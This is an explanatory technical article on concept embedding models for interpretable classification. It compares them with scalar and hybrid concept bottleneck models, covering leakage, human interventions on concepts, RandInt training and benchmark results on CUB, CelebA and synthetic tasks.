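# Concept embedding models: representing each concept with learned vectors

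## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of missing concepts

A concept embedding model (CEM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts which of a fixed list of human-named properties, called concepts, the input has, such as whether a bird in a photograph has white wings. It then predicts a label, such as the bird's species, from its internal representation of those concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) proposed the design to fix a problem that an older design, the concept bottleneck model, has when its list of concepts is incomplete. A CEM stores each concept as a mixture of two learned vectors, where the older model uses a single number.

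### One number per concept

An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a label through layers of unnamed numbers, so a radiologist who disagrees with its output has nothing inside it to correct. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) matched each number in one layer to a named concept. This revived an idea from 2009 systems for recognizing faces and animals, which end-to-end networks had since overtaken in accuracy.

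A scalar concept bottleneck model, or scalar CBM, represents each concept with one number. It has two parts. A concept encoder, g, takes the input x and produces k numbers, one for each concept. A label predictor, f, then produces the label from those k numbers alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). The layer of k numbers between them is the bottleneck. A developer can convert almost any neural network into a scalar CBM by resizing a layer to k units and adding a penalty to the training objective that pushes each unit towards the true value of its concept. Training therefore needs examples with concept labels as well as final labels, but the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

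Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images while f learns to predict the label from the true concept values, and the two meet only at test time. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

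where L_Y penalises a wrong label, L_C penalises a wrong value for concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. With λ near zero the model is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. On a task with 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of test photographs, the joint model 19.9 per cent and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent. On knee x-rays, with ten radiological signs as concepts and the severity of arthritis as the target, all three versions did at least as well as the ordinary network. The bottleneck does not always cost accuracy, then, but on the birds it did, and joint training recovered most of the loss.

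The label predictor can receive either a logit or a probability for each yes-or-no concept. The logit, ℓ, is the encoder's raw output, a real number that is positive when the model predicts "yes". The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. In the joint bird model, Koh and colleagues measured an error of 19.9 per cent with logits and 22.4 per cent with probabilities, and suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder. However, a person can overwrite probabilities directly.

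### Correcting a concept

That overwriting is called an intervention. In an example adapted from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the encoder processes a photograph of a raven and gives high probabilities to "black", "black beak" and "medium size", and the label predictor outputs "crow". A user who cannot name the species can still judge that the bird is large. The user's answer sets "large" to 1 and the other sizes to 0, leaving the remaining concept values unchanged. The label predictor then runs on the edited list and outputs "raven". One answer sets several concepts here because the sizes are mutually exclusive, and experiments on birds usually correct such groups together. Logits have no natural value for "true" or "false", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that logit's values over the training data for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false".

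The researchers tested this by using each dataset's own concept labels in place of a person's corrections. Correcting two concepts per knee x-ray cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Bird accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The researchers called the bird results optimistic because a real expert makes mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

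How much corrections help depends a good deal on the training scheme. Independent models gained most, as one would expect, because their label predictor learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In a joint knee model with λ set very low, error rose slightly when true values replaced the predicted ones. A correct answer from a person can therefore make the label prediction worse, most likely in a task whose concepts are not enough to predict the label.

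### When the list leaves something out

A concept set is incomplete when it omits information needed to predict the label. The formal definition uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the input, C is the true values of all the labelled concepts and Y is the label, the set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) > 0, which means the input still holds information about the label once every concept value is known.

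*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying an animal as a reptile without the concept "scales". Suppose the only labelled concepts are "four legs" and "lays eggs", and the pictures show lizards and frogs in equal numbers. Both animals have the values (1, 1), so a label predictor that receives only true concept values must give both the same answer and will be wrong on half the pictures. The scales are visible in the image, but no concept in the bottleneck represents them.

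Joint training can make up for a missing concept by encoding extra information in the values of the other concepts. For example, the encoder can output 0.99 for "four legs" on lizards and 0.80 on frogs. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy stays perfect, but the difference between them separates reptiles from amphibians. The value then no longer represents only whether the animal has four legs. If a user looks at a frog and confirms that it has four legs, the intervention replaces 0.80 with 1, which erases the extra information and may turn a correct label into a wrong one. A scalar CBM with a missing concept therefore either loses accuracy or distorts its concept values.

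Both outcomes appear in an experiment by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). They drew three independent random numbers and computed seven input features from them. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They then withheld the third concept. With the true values of the other two, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, because the two agree half the time and so determine the label, and otherwise the label depends on the missing concept, which is equally likely to be true or false. (The paper gives this limit as about 83 per cent, which is too high; its own network trained on the true values reached 75.) Jointly trained scalar CBMs with only those two concepts exceeded 90 per cent accuracy when λ was small, but fell well below the accuracy of an ordinary network when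 λ was large.

The surplus had to come through the two concept units. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by using each unit's output to predict the sign of the third number. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The two units scored about 0.75, even though the three numbers were unrelated.

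The same pattern appears in real images, but it is weaker. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained scalar CBMs on the bird photographs, once with all the concepts and once with a quarter of the concept groups. They used a different image network from Koh and colleagues. With fewer concepts, species accuracy fell from 60.3 to 44.8 per cent for the independent model and from 78.2 to 68.4 per cent for the joint model with logits, which varied widely between runs. The joint model's average concept AUC stayed near 93 per cent in both cases, so the quality of its concept predictions did not reveal the loss in species accuracy.

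### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's representation that does not follow from the concept's true value. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, the extra information is about the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a photo classifier whose value for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps predict "male". In interconcept leakage, the extra information is about other concepts. For example, the value for "black wings" might partly reveal the length of the beak, beyond any connection between the two in real birds.

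Missing concepts make leakage more likely, and Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe them as the typical case in practice. Leakage can occur even when the concept encoder and the label predictor are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining image. A second network, trained afterwards on the encoder's probabilities alone, predicted whether each digit was odd or even. Without leakage its accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. The encoder had never received the odd-or-even labels, but its probabilities varied with each image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance carries information about the digit's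 shape.

High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts explain the label. In a test on digits, the same researchers replaced meaningful concepts with 100 arbitrary ones, made by slicing the space of images at random. Using the predicted probabilities of these concepts to tell odd digits from even ones gave 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent using their true yes-or-no values.

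One defence is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 and train the encoder without the label. Parisini and colleagues regard such "hard" models as free of leakage by definition. But rounding doesn't supply the missing concept, so the lizard and the frog again have identical concept values.

### Adding unlabelled units

One remedy for an incomplete concept list is to add a unit to the bottleneck with no concept label. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the three-number task, hoping that a third unit would learn the missing concept and that the two named units would then carry no information about it. Across repeated runs, however, the third unit predicted the missing sign with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, which means that it sometimes learned the concept but often did not. The named units still carried information about the sign, with AUCs just under 0.7.

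Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this design the hybrid CBM in 2022 and tested it at scale. It improved accuracy, reaching 30.2 per cent on a face-recognition task with missing concepts, against 25.1 per cent for a scalar CBM that used probabilities. However, interventions had little effect on it. Koh and colleagues had foreseen this problem when they discussed adding a direct path from input to label, which may carry the concept a person is trying to correct. If the unlabelled units also encode wing colour, the label predictor can keep using the old colour after the user changes the named unit. This was easy in the hybrid for birds, which had 1,680 unlabelled units beside its 112 concepts.

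In his 2026 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrids with few extra units still responded to corrections, while one with 500 extra units and 22 concepts did not. Adding a training term that penalised wrong labels after every concept had been set to its true value restored the response. The effect of corrections depends on how strongly the label predictor learns to rely on the named units, and ordinary joint training does little to encourage that reliance.

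### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence on these models comes from a few image collections. The most common is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not bird experts, labelled the photographs with 312 attributes. Because these labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues assigned concepts by species. If more than half the photographs of crows were labelled "black wings", every crow received that label. They kept the 112 concepts present in at least ten species, which form 28 groups such as wing colour and size. Each species therefore has its own fixed profile of concept values, and the set is complete by construction, which is convenient for experiments but unlike most real tasks.

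Researchers study missing concepts by removing some of the concepts from a dataset. The usual incomplete version of CUB keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. A harsher test uses Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of animal pictures, and keeps 9 of its 85 attributes. The CelebA task, built from photographs of celebrities, is incomplete by design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight most evenly balanced facial attributes and made each of their 2⁸ = 256 combinations a class, but supplied only six of the eight as concepts. Even when all six are known, four classes remain possible, and every model has low accuracy on CelebA.

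Researchers report three measures. Label accuracy is the share of test inputs given the right label. Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that are correct, but it is misleadingly high when most concepts are absent from most images. On CUB, absences outnumber presences by about nine to one, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Many papers therefore report the average concept AUC instead.

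The intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number of concepts, or groups of concepts, that a person has corrected, starting from the accuracy with no corrections. A rising curve means that the label predictor uses the corrections, and a flat one, as with the large hybrids, means that it makes little use of them. In a scalar CBM, correcting every concept replaces every number in the bottleneck with its true value. The label predictor then has no other information from the image, so its accuracy cannot exceed what the concepts alone allow. In the three-number task with one concept withheld, that limit is 75 per cent, even for a model that scored above 90 per cent before any corrections.

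## How a concept embedding model works

A CEM computes two vectors for each concept from the image, and a single probability sets how much of each vector reaches the label predictor. A person who corrects the concept changes the probability but not the vectors, so any extra information in the vectors remains. In a scalar CBM, a correction overwrites the only number the model holds for the concept, along with any extra information stored in it.

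### Two vectors for each concept

The first part of the model is a backbone, an ordinary neural network ψ that turns the input x into a short list of numbers, h = ψ(x), called the latent code. For images of birds and faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard pretrained image network, and changed its last layer to output 16 numbers.

Two small layers per concept then take h as their input. For concept i they compute

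cᵢ⁺ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺)  and  cᵢ⁻ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻).

The active embedding cᵢ⁺ represents the concept as true, and the inactive embedding cᵢ⁻ represents it as false. Each is a vector of m numbers. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones towards zero. More complex generators would also work, but the researchers gave each generator one layer to limit the size of models with many concepts.

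The model computes both embeddings for every image, whether or not the concept is present. For a photograph of a bird with black wings, it still computes an inactive embedding for "black wings".

The model has two learned vectors per concept so that a user can correct it by answering yes or no. Each answer corresponds to one of the vectors. With only one vector per concept, a user who disagreed with the model would have to supply 16 replacement numbers, which a person cannot do. The researchers also argue that the pair lets the model build up evidence for and against a concept separately.

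### From the vectors to a label

A scoring function looks at the two embeddings together and estimates the probability that the concept is true:

pᵢ = σ(W_s[cᵢ⁺, cᵢ⁻] + b_s).

The square brackets denote concatenation of the two vectors, which gives 2m numbers, and σ is the sigmoid function. All concepts share the weights W_s and bias b_s, so the generators must produce embeddings for which the same weighted sum shows whether each concept, from beak length to wing colour, is present.

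The probability then mixes the two embeddings into one:

ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.

The mixture is the active embedding when pᵢ is 1, the inactive embedding when pᵢ is 0, and a blend of the two for values in between. The model joins the k mixtures end to end to form the bottleneck g(x) = [ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ], which it passes to the label predictor. This bottleneck has k·m numbers, while a scalar CBM's has k. For the bird data, that is 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

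The label predictor f is a single linear layer. Its score for label y is

s_y = b_y + Σᵢ w_y,ᵢ · ĉᵢ,

where w_y,ᵢ is a list of m weights for concept i and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The label with the highest score is the prediction. The user sees the list of probabilities p₁ to pₖ, as in a scalar CBM, and these serve as the explanation of the label.

The hybrid CBM for birds had a bottleneck of the same size, 1,792 numbers, but correcting one concept changes only one of them. In a CEM, correcting one concept changes 16, and correcting every concept can change all 1,792.

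A concept embedding model (CEM) adds one layer between a backbone and a label predictor. The *Concept Embeddings tutorial* for PyTorch Explain, a software library of concept-based models, builds a small CEM this way, with embeddings of eight numbers and a linear label predictor that takes k·m inputs.

### Training objective and size

Training adjusts all the parts at once, by minimising the average over the training examples of

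L_task(y, f(g(x))) + α · L_concept(c, p(x)).

The first term is the cross-entropy of the label prediction, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The second is the same kind of penalty for the concepts. For a single concept whose true value cᵢ is 0 or 1, it equals −[cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]. The weight α corresponds to λ in a jointly trained scalar CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 for the birds and to 1 for the faces and the synthetic tasks. On the two image datasets, they also reweighted the concept penalty because some concepts are much rarer than others. The README for their released code gives a default α of 0.01, so a bird model trained with the default gives the concepts 1/500 of the weight used in the published experiments.

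If h has n numbers and there are L labels, the parts after the backbone have the following numbers of parameters. The totals are worked out for the bird model (k = 112, m = n = 16, L = 200).

| Part | Formula | Bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding generators | 2km(n + 1) | 60,928 |
| Scoring function | 2m + 1 | 33 |
| Label predictor | L(km + 1) | 358,600 |
| Total | | 419,561 |

ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so these parts add only about 2 per cent. Most of the addition comes from the label predictor, which would need 22,600 parameters in a scalar CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shared the scoring function across concepts to reduce the number of parameters, but this makes little difference at this size because 112 separate functions would have added only 3,663. They found that each pass through the training data took less than 10 per cent longer, and that the number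 of passes needed did not differ significantly.

All 1,792 numbers in the bottleneck are computed from the 16 in h, so the embeddings can't hold any information about the image that isn't in h. The larger bottleneck mainly lets the model organize that information by concept.

### A correction worked through

Take the reptile task again, with "four legs" and "lays eggs" as the only labelled concepts. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and tall grass hides a lizard's legs. For "four legs", the model computes c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1) and p = 0.1. The label predictor's weights for "reptile" on this concept are (1, −1). We can leave out its bias and the "lays eggs" concept because they stay the same throughout.

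The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9), which contributes 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 to the score for "reptile". A user who can see the legs sets p to 1. The mixture becomes (2, 0), which contributes 2, so the correction raises the score by 2.7.

Suppose a second photograph shows a frog in the same grass. The model again gives "four legs" a probability of 0.1, but it produces different embeddings for this image, c⁺ = (1, 2) and c⁻ = (0, 0). The user makes the same correction.

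| | Lizard | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Active embedding | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Inactive embedding | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Mixture at p = 0.1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Score before | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Mixture at p = 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Score after | 2 | −1 |
| Change | +2.7 | −0.9 |

The same answer to the same question raises the reptile score for the lizard and lowers it for the frog, which is the desired result here. The second number in the active embedding can encode information that the concept list omits, such as smooth skin, and the correction passes that information to the label predictor at full strength.

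In this invented example, a single scoring function can give both images the same probability. The entries in each pair of embeddings add up to 3, so if all four weights are −0.4 and the bias is −1, the logit is −0.4 × 3 − 1 = −2.2 and the sigmoid gives 0.10 for both images.

### The effect of a correction in general

The change in the table follows from a short calculation. Before the correction, concept i contributes w·(pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻) to the score of a label. Afterwards the true value c stands in place of p. Subtracting the first from the second gives

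w·[(c − p)c⁺ + ((1 − c) − (1 − p))c⁻] = (c − p) · w·(c⁺ − c⁻).

The first factor, c − p, is the model's error about the concept. The second is the difference the concept makes to the label's score in this image. For the lizard, the formula gives 0.9 × (1, −1)·(2, −1) = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and for the frog, 0.9 × (1, −1)·(1, 2) = 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

As Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note in *Learning to Receive Help*, a scalar CBM that uses probabilities is the special case in which c⁺ is always 1 and c⁻ is always 0. A correction then changes the class score by (c − p)·w, where the error c − p can vary between images but w is fixed. With a weight of 3 on "four legs", the correction would raise the reptile score by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for both the lizard and the frog. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) give the same expression in *When Lower Harm Misleads* for linear models that work from concept probabilities.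 They add that in the CEMs they trained on breast ultrasound scans, the effect also depends on the image, through the embeddings.

In both designs, if the label predictor is linear, the effects of several corrections on the label scores add up, so the order of the corrections does not affect the final scores. The change in a label's probability is less regular because it also depends on the other labels' scores. With a deeper label predictor, the formula no longer holds and the effects no longer simply add up.

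Rearranging the score makes the difference between the two designs plainer. For any label, a CEM with a linear label predictor computes

s = [b + Σᵢ wᵢ·cᵢ⁻(x)] + Σᵢ pᵢ · [wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺(x) − cᵢ⁻(x))].

This is a weighted sum of the concept probabilities, as in a scalar CBM, except that the network computes new weights for each image. It also computes a new starting value, shown in the first bracket, which is the score the label would get if every concept were absent. For the lizard, "four legs" has a weight of 3 and adds −1 to the starting value, while for the frog it has a weight of −1 and adds 0.

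That freedom makes predictions harder to interpret. In a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor, a single table of weights shows how much "four legs" counts towards "reptile" for every input. In *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024) argue that the individual numbers in a concept embedding have no meaning of their own, so a linear layer on top of them does not give a readable prediction. In one of the alternatives they propose, a network uses the embeddings to output a weight between −1 and 1 for each concept and each input, along with an optional bias. The model then applies these weights to the predicted concepts.

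Anyone with access to a CEM can use the rearranged formula to compute its weights for a given image, which partly answers the objection. But the starting value also depends on the image, and no concept name describes the information it contains. In principle, the starting value could determine the label while the named concepts have weights close to zero.

The design also doesn't guarantee that a correction helps. If the model produced the frog's embeddings for a lizard, the user's true answer would push the score the wrong way. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies such harmful corrections in hybrid CBMs.

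### RandInt

The architecture alone does not ensure that a correction has an effect. Suppose the two generators for a concept output the same vector, (2, 0), for some image. The mixture is then (2, 0) for every value of p, so the user's correction changes nothing. The concept penalty does not rule this out, because the scoring function can still predict the concept from the repeated vector. The label penalty does not rule it out either if that vector already contains enough information to predict the label.

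Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added RandInt, which makes corrections part of training. At each training step it replaces the predicted probability of each concept with the true value, with probability 0.25 and independently of the other concepts. The mixture becomes

ĉᵢ = qᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − qᵢ)cᵢ⁻,  where qᵢ = μᵢcᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)pᵢ.

The switch μᵢ is 1 if the true value cᵢ replaces the prediction and 0 otherwise. The same formula applies when a person corrects the model, except that the person sets the switches instead of drawing them at random. After training, RandInt is off, and the model uses its own probabilities unless someone corrects them. RandInt adds almost nothing to the training time, because it only multiplies the probabilities by a random mask.

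The replacement changes which embedding learns from the label. Training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each number to reduce the penalty. If G is the gradient of the label penalty with respect to the mixture ĉᵢ, the active embedding receives qᵢG and the inactive one receives (1 − qᵢ)G. Suppose the half-hidden lizard is a training image. Without RandInt, qᵢ is the predicted 0.1, so nine tenths of the label's gradient goes to the inactive embedding even though the animal has four legs. When RandInt replaces the prediction, qᵢ is 1 and the whole gradient goes to the active embedding. If the animal did not have four legs, the replacement would set qᵢ to 0 and the whole gradient would go to the inactive embedding.

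The concept penalty is not affected, because it still uses the predicted probability and continues to train both embeddings through the scoring function. When the true value replaces a concept's predicted probability in a training step, the label penalty cannot adjust that probability to improve the label prediction in that step. The embeddings are not completely separated, since the label's gradient also passes back into the backbone, and any change to h changes both of them.

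The formula also implies that RandInt matters most where concept predictions are wrong or uncertain. If the predicted probability is 0.99 for a concept that is present, replacing it with 1 barely changes the mixture or the gradients.

#### The comparison with dropout

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Dropout can be viewed as training a huge number of smaller networks that share weights, with the finished network as their average. RandInt likewise draws one of 2ᵏ possible patterns of replacements, or about 5 × 10³³ for the bird dataset. In each pattern, some embeddings learn from the concept label alone, and others from both the concept label and the final label.

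RandInt resembles dropout in that both sample at random. But dropout removes information from the network, while RandInt supplies correct information and so rewards the label predictor for using it. The researchers argue that RandInt does act much like dropout in a scalar CBM with an incomplete concept set. There the replacement value is just 1 or 0, so the label's gradient has no embedding to train through that concept, and any information the encoder had stored in the exact value, such as 0.99 rather than 0.80, is lost for that step. The label predictor may then learn to depend less on the concept, which would weaken its response to corrections. In a CEM, the gradient still reaches the correct embedding and can adjust it. If the concept set is complete, the researchers expect a scalar CBM to behave increasingly like an independently trained one as the replacement probability approaches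 1.

In his later paper, Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an approximate way of minimising the label error that remains after someone has corrected every concept. He hypothesises that this favours the simplest solution, because when a concept's true value regularly appears in a known place in the bottleneck, it is easier for the label predictor to take it from there than for the encoder to store it again elsewhere.

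The approximation is loose. On average, RandInt moves each mixing value a quarter of the way from the prediction to the truth, since the expected value of qᵢ is pᵢ + 0.25(cᵢ − pᵢ). With 112 concepts, it replaces about 28 at a time. The chance that it replaces all of them or none of them is practically zero, even though the model works entirely from its own predictions when nobody corrects it.

#### The choice of 0.25

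The researchers chose the value from trials on the bird dataset. Higher probabilities made the model respond better to corrections but slightly less accurate without them, and most of the improvement had appeared by about 0.25. *V-CEM* (2025) and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) also use the method in training. The latter divides concepts into finer ones and applies the CEM's correction rule to the broad ones.

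RandInt is still a crude imitation of a human adviser. It draws each concept separately, so it can set "white wings" to true while leaving a high predicted probability for "brown wings". It is also equally likely to correct any concept, and it penalises a wrong label equally no matter how many true values the model has received. *Learning to Receive Help* criticises these last two features and replaces the random draw with a learned choice of concepts.

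### What a correction leaves in place

Correcting one concept does not change the model's estimates of the others. If a user confirms that a bird has webbed feet, the mixture for that concept changes, but the probability of "long neck" stays the same, even if the two features usually occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the separate probabilities of a CEM with linked ones, so that one correction can update the rest.

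The correction also leaves the embeddings unchanged, because the user only chooses between two vectors that the model has already computed from the image. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) observe in *V-CEM* that a corrected concept still depends on the input in a CEM, but not in a scalar CBM. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a correction to a scalar CBM as a change that is the same for every image.

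Scalar CBMs and CEMs differ most when a person corrects every concept. A fully corrected scalar CBM cannot separate the lizard from the frog, since both concepts are true of each. A fully corrected CEM still has (2, 0) in the "four legs" position for the lizard and (1, 2) for the frog. These contribute 2 and −1 to the reptile score, which can be enough to tell the animals apart. An incomplete concept set therefore does not limit a fully corrected CEM in the way it limits a fully corrected scalar CBM.

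When a user sets a concept's value, any errors in the chosen embedding also remain. If the backbone mistakes wet skin for scales and the active embedding for "four legs" encodes that mistake, a user who confirms the legs passes the mistake on at full weight. Noise in a photograph can distort h and, through it, both embeddings of every concept. The user can then only choose between distorted vectors, which is why corrections to a CEM can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

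## The first experiments: accuracy, alignment and interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the CEM on five classification tasks, three built from random numbers and two from photographs. They wanted to know whether it could match the accuracy of an ordinary network while predicting concepts well and responding to corrections. Other researchers adopted the design because of these results.

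### Tasks and models

In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether the first number exceeds 0.5 and whether the second does. The label is 1 if exactly one concept is true. The concepts determine the label, so the set of concepts is complete.

The Trigonometric task adapts the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues. The concepts are still the signs of three random numbers, and the model receives seven features computed from those numbers, but the label is now whether the first two numbers add up to more than zero. If those two have the same sign, the concepts determine the label. If their signs differ, the label depends on which number is further from zero, which the concepts don't show. A model given only the true concept values can therefore be at most 75 per cent accurate.

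In the Dot task, the model receives the sum and difference of two random arrows in a plane and must predict whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Each concept records only which side of a fixed line one of the arrows points to. The angle is under 90 degrees three times out of four when the arrows point to the same side, and one time out of four when they point to opposite sides, so predictions from the concepts alone can again be at most 75 per cent accurate. The researchers designed Dot to show the advantage of embeddings over single numbers. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), several of whose authors also worked on the CEM, describes the shortage of information in Dot and CelebA as "imposed by construction".

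The photograph tasks used CUB with all 112 concepts and CelebA with six of its eight attributes. To save computing time, the researchers shrank the CelebA images to 64 by 64 pixels and kept only every twelfth one, which left about 46 training images for each of the 256 classes.

The first experiments compared the CEM with four other models. Two were jointly trained scalar CBMs, one passing rounded concept values to the label predictor and the other passing probabilities. The third was a hybrid CBM with as many numbers in its bottleneck as the CEM, and the fourth was the same network trained without concept labels. All five models had the same backbone and a linear label predictor, but the scalar CBMs had much narrower bottlenecks. Each CEM embedding had 128 numbers in the synthetic tasks, so the CEM's bottleneck had 256 numbers on XOR and Dot, compared with two for the scalar CBMs.

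### Label accuracy

The researchers trained every model five times from different random starting points. The table gives the mean label accuracy in per cent.

| | No concepts | Scalar, rounded | Scalar, probabilities | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometric | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
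| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report in their main text that the CEM's label accuracy was up to 45 points higher than that of scalar CBMs on Dot, and 5 points higher than that of the network without concepts on CelebA. The exact means in their appendix give differences of about 49 and 3.8 points. All the concept-based models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the CEM achieved its higher label accuracy without predicting concepts less accurately.

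The hybrid matched the CEM on the synthetic tasks and did almost as well on CelebA, where both beat the network without concepts. The gain on CelebA seems to come from combining concept labels with extra capacity in the bottleneck, rather than from having two embeddings per concept. The case for the CEM over the hybrid therefore depends mainly on how the two models represent concepts and respond to corrections.

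On the Trigonometric task, the scalar CBM with probabilities reached 98.4 per cent accuracy, although the true concept values allow at most 75 per cent. Its probabilities must have carried information about the size of each number as well as its sign. Rounding removes most of this information, and the rounded model scored close to the 75 per cent limit. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen the same effect in a small task with three mutually exclusive concepts, where a predictor reached 74.5 per cent from the true values and 95.9 per cent from predicted probabilities. On Dot, a single probability per concept is less useful. It can reflect how far an arrow extends to one side of the line, but the label also depends on how far the arrow extends along the line.

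The CUB result is harder to interpret. The CEM led by about 4 points with a complete concept set, so missing concepts cannot explain the difference. The hybrid's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 64.3 to 77.7, and in a separate experiment it reached 77.2 per cent with only a quarter of the concepts, which suggests that its training on the full set was unstable. Koh and colleagues had also obtained higher accuracy with a different image network, both for a joint scalar CBM with probabilities and for an ordinary network. The CUB figures therefore compare the models under one training recipe and do not show the highest accuracy each design can reach. The models ranked in the same order when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller backbone, ResNet-18.

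With only 28 randomly chosen CUB concepts, the CEM reached 76.8 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with all 112, while the scalar CBMs lost much more. Accuracy levelled off once each concept's embedding had about 8 to 16 numbers. Even with two numbers per concept, the CEM was less than 1.5 points behind an ordinary network of the same size on the reduced CUB task.

### The effect of a linear label predictor

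The scalar CBMs failed on XOR even though its concept set is complete. The cause is the linear label predictor. It gives label 1 the score s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ and chooses that label when s is positive. For XOR, the score must be positive for the concept values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But

s(1,0) + s(0,1) = 2b + w₁ + w₂ = s(0,0) + s(1,1),

and the same sum cannot be both positive and negative. No choice of weights works, however accurate the concepts are. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, name counting as another task on which a linear layer over concepts can fail.

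The CEM's label predictor is also linear, but the network computes each embedding from the whole input. Suppose each embedding for the first concept is a single number. When the second input number is below 0.5, the active embedding is +1 and the inactive one is −1, and the signs reverse when it is above 0.5. The mixture is then positive exactly when one concept is true and the other false, so a linear layer can predict the label from it.

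In this solution, the vector for the first concept holds information about the second. Any CEM that solves XOR with a linear layer needs similar leakage between concepts. If each vector depended only on its own concept, the score would again be a sum of two separate terms, which cannot solve XOR, as argued above. The CEM's 99.2 per cent accuracy therefore requires leakage, even though no concept is missing from the task.

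A scalar CBM can solve XOR without leakage if its label predictor is non-linear. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) tested scalar CBMs with non-linear label predictors on other tasks, using rounded concept values. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities. They counted an answer as correct only if every output was right.

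| | Scalar, linear | Scalar, non-linear | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, all concepts | 0.0 | 97.4 | 92.4 |
| Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, three attributes as labels | 49.0 | 50.3 | 65.4 |

With all the concepts, a small neural network on top of the scalar values did better than the CEM. When the concepts for 0 and 1 were missing, the network scored 20 points lower than the CEM. On CelebA, where the concepts are also incomplete, the non-linear predictor added only about 1 point. The embeddings have a clear advantage over single numbers when concepts are missing, but a comparison between two linear predictors can overstate this advantage.

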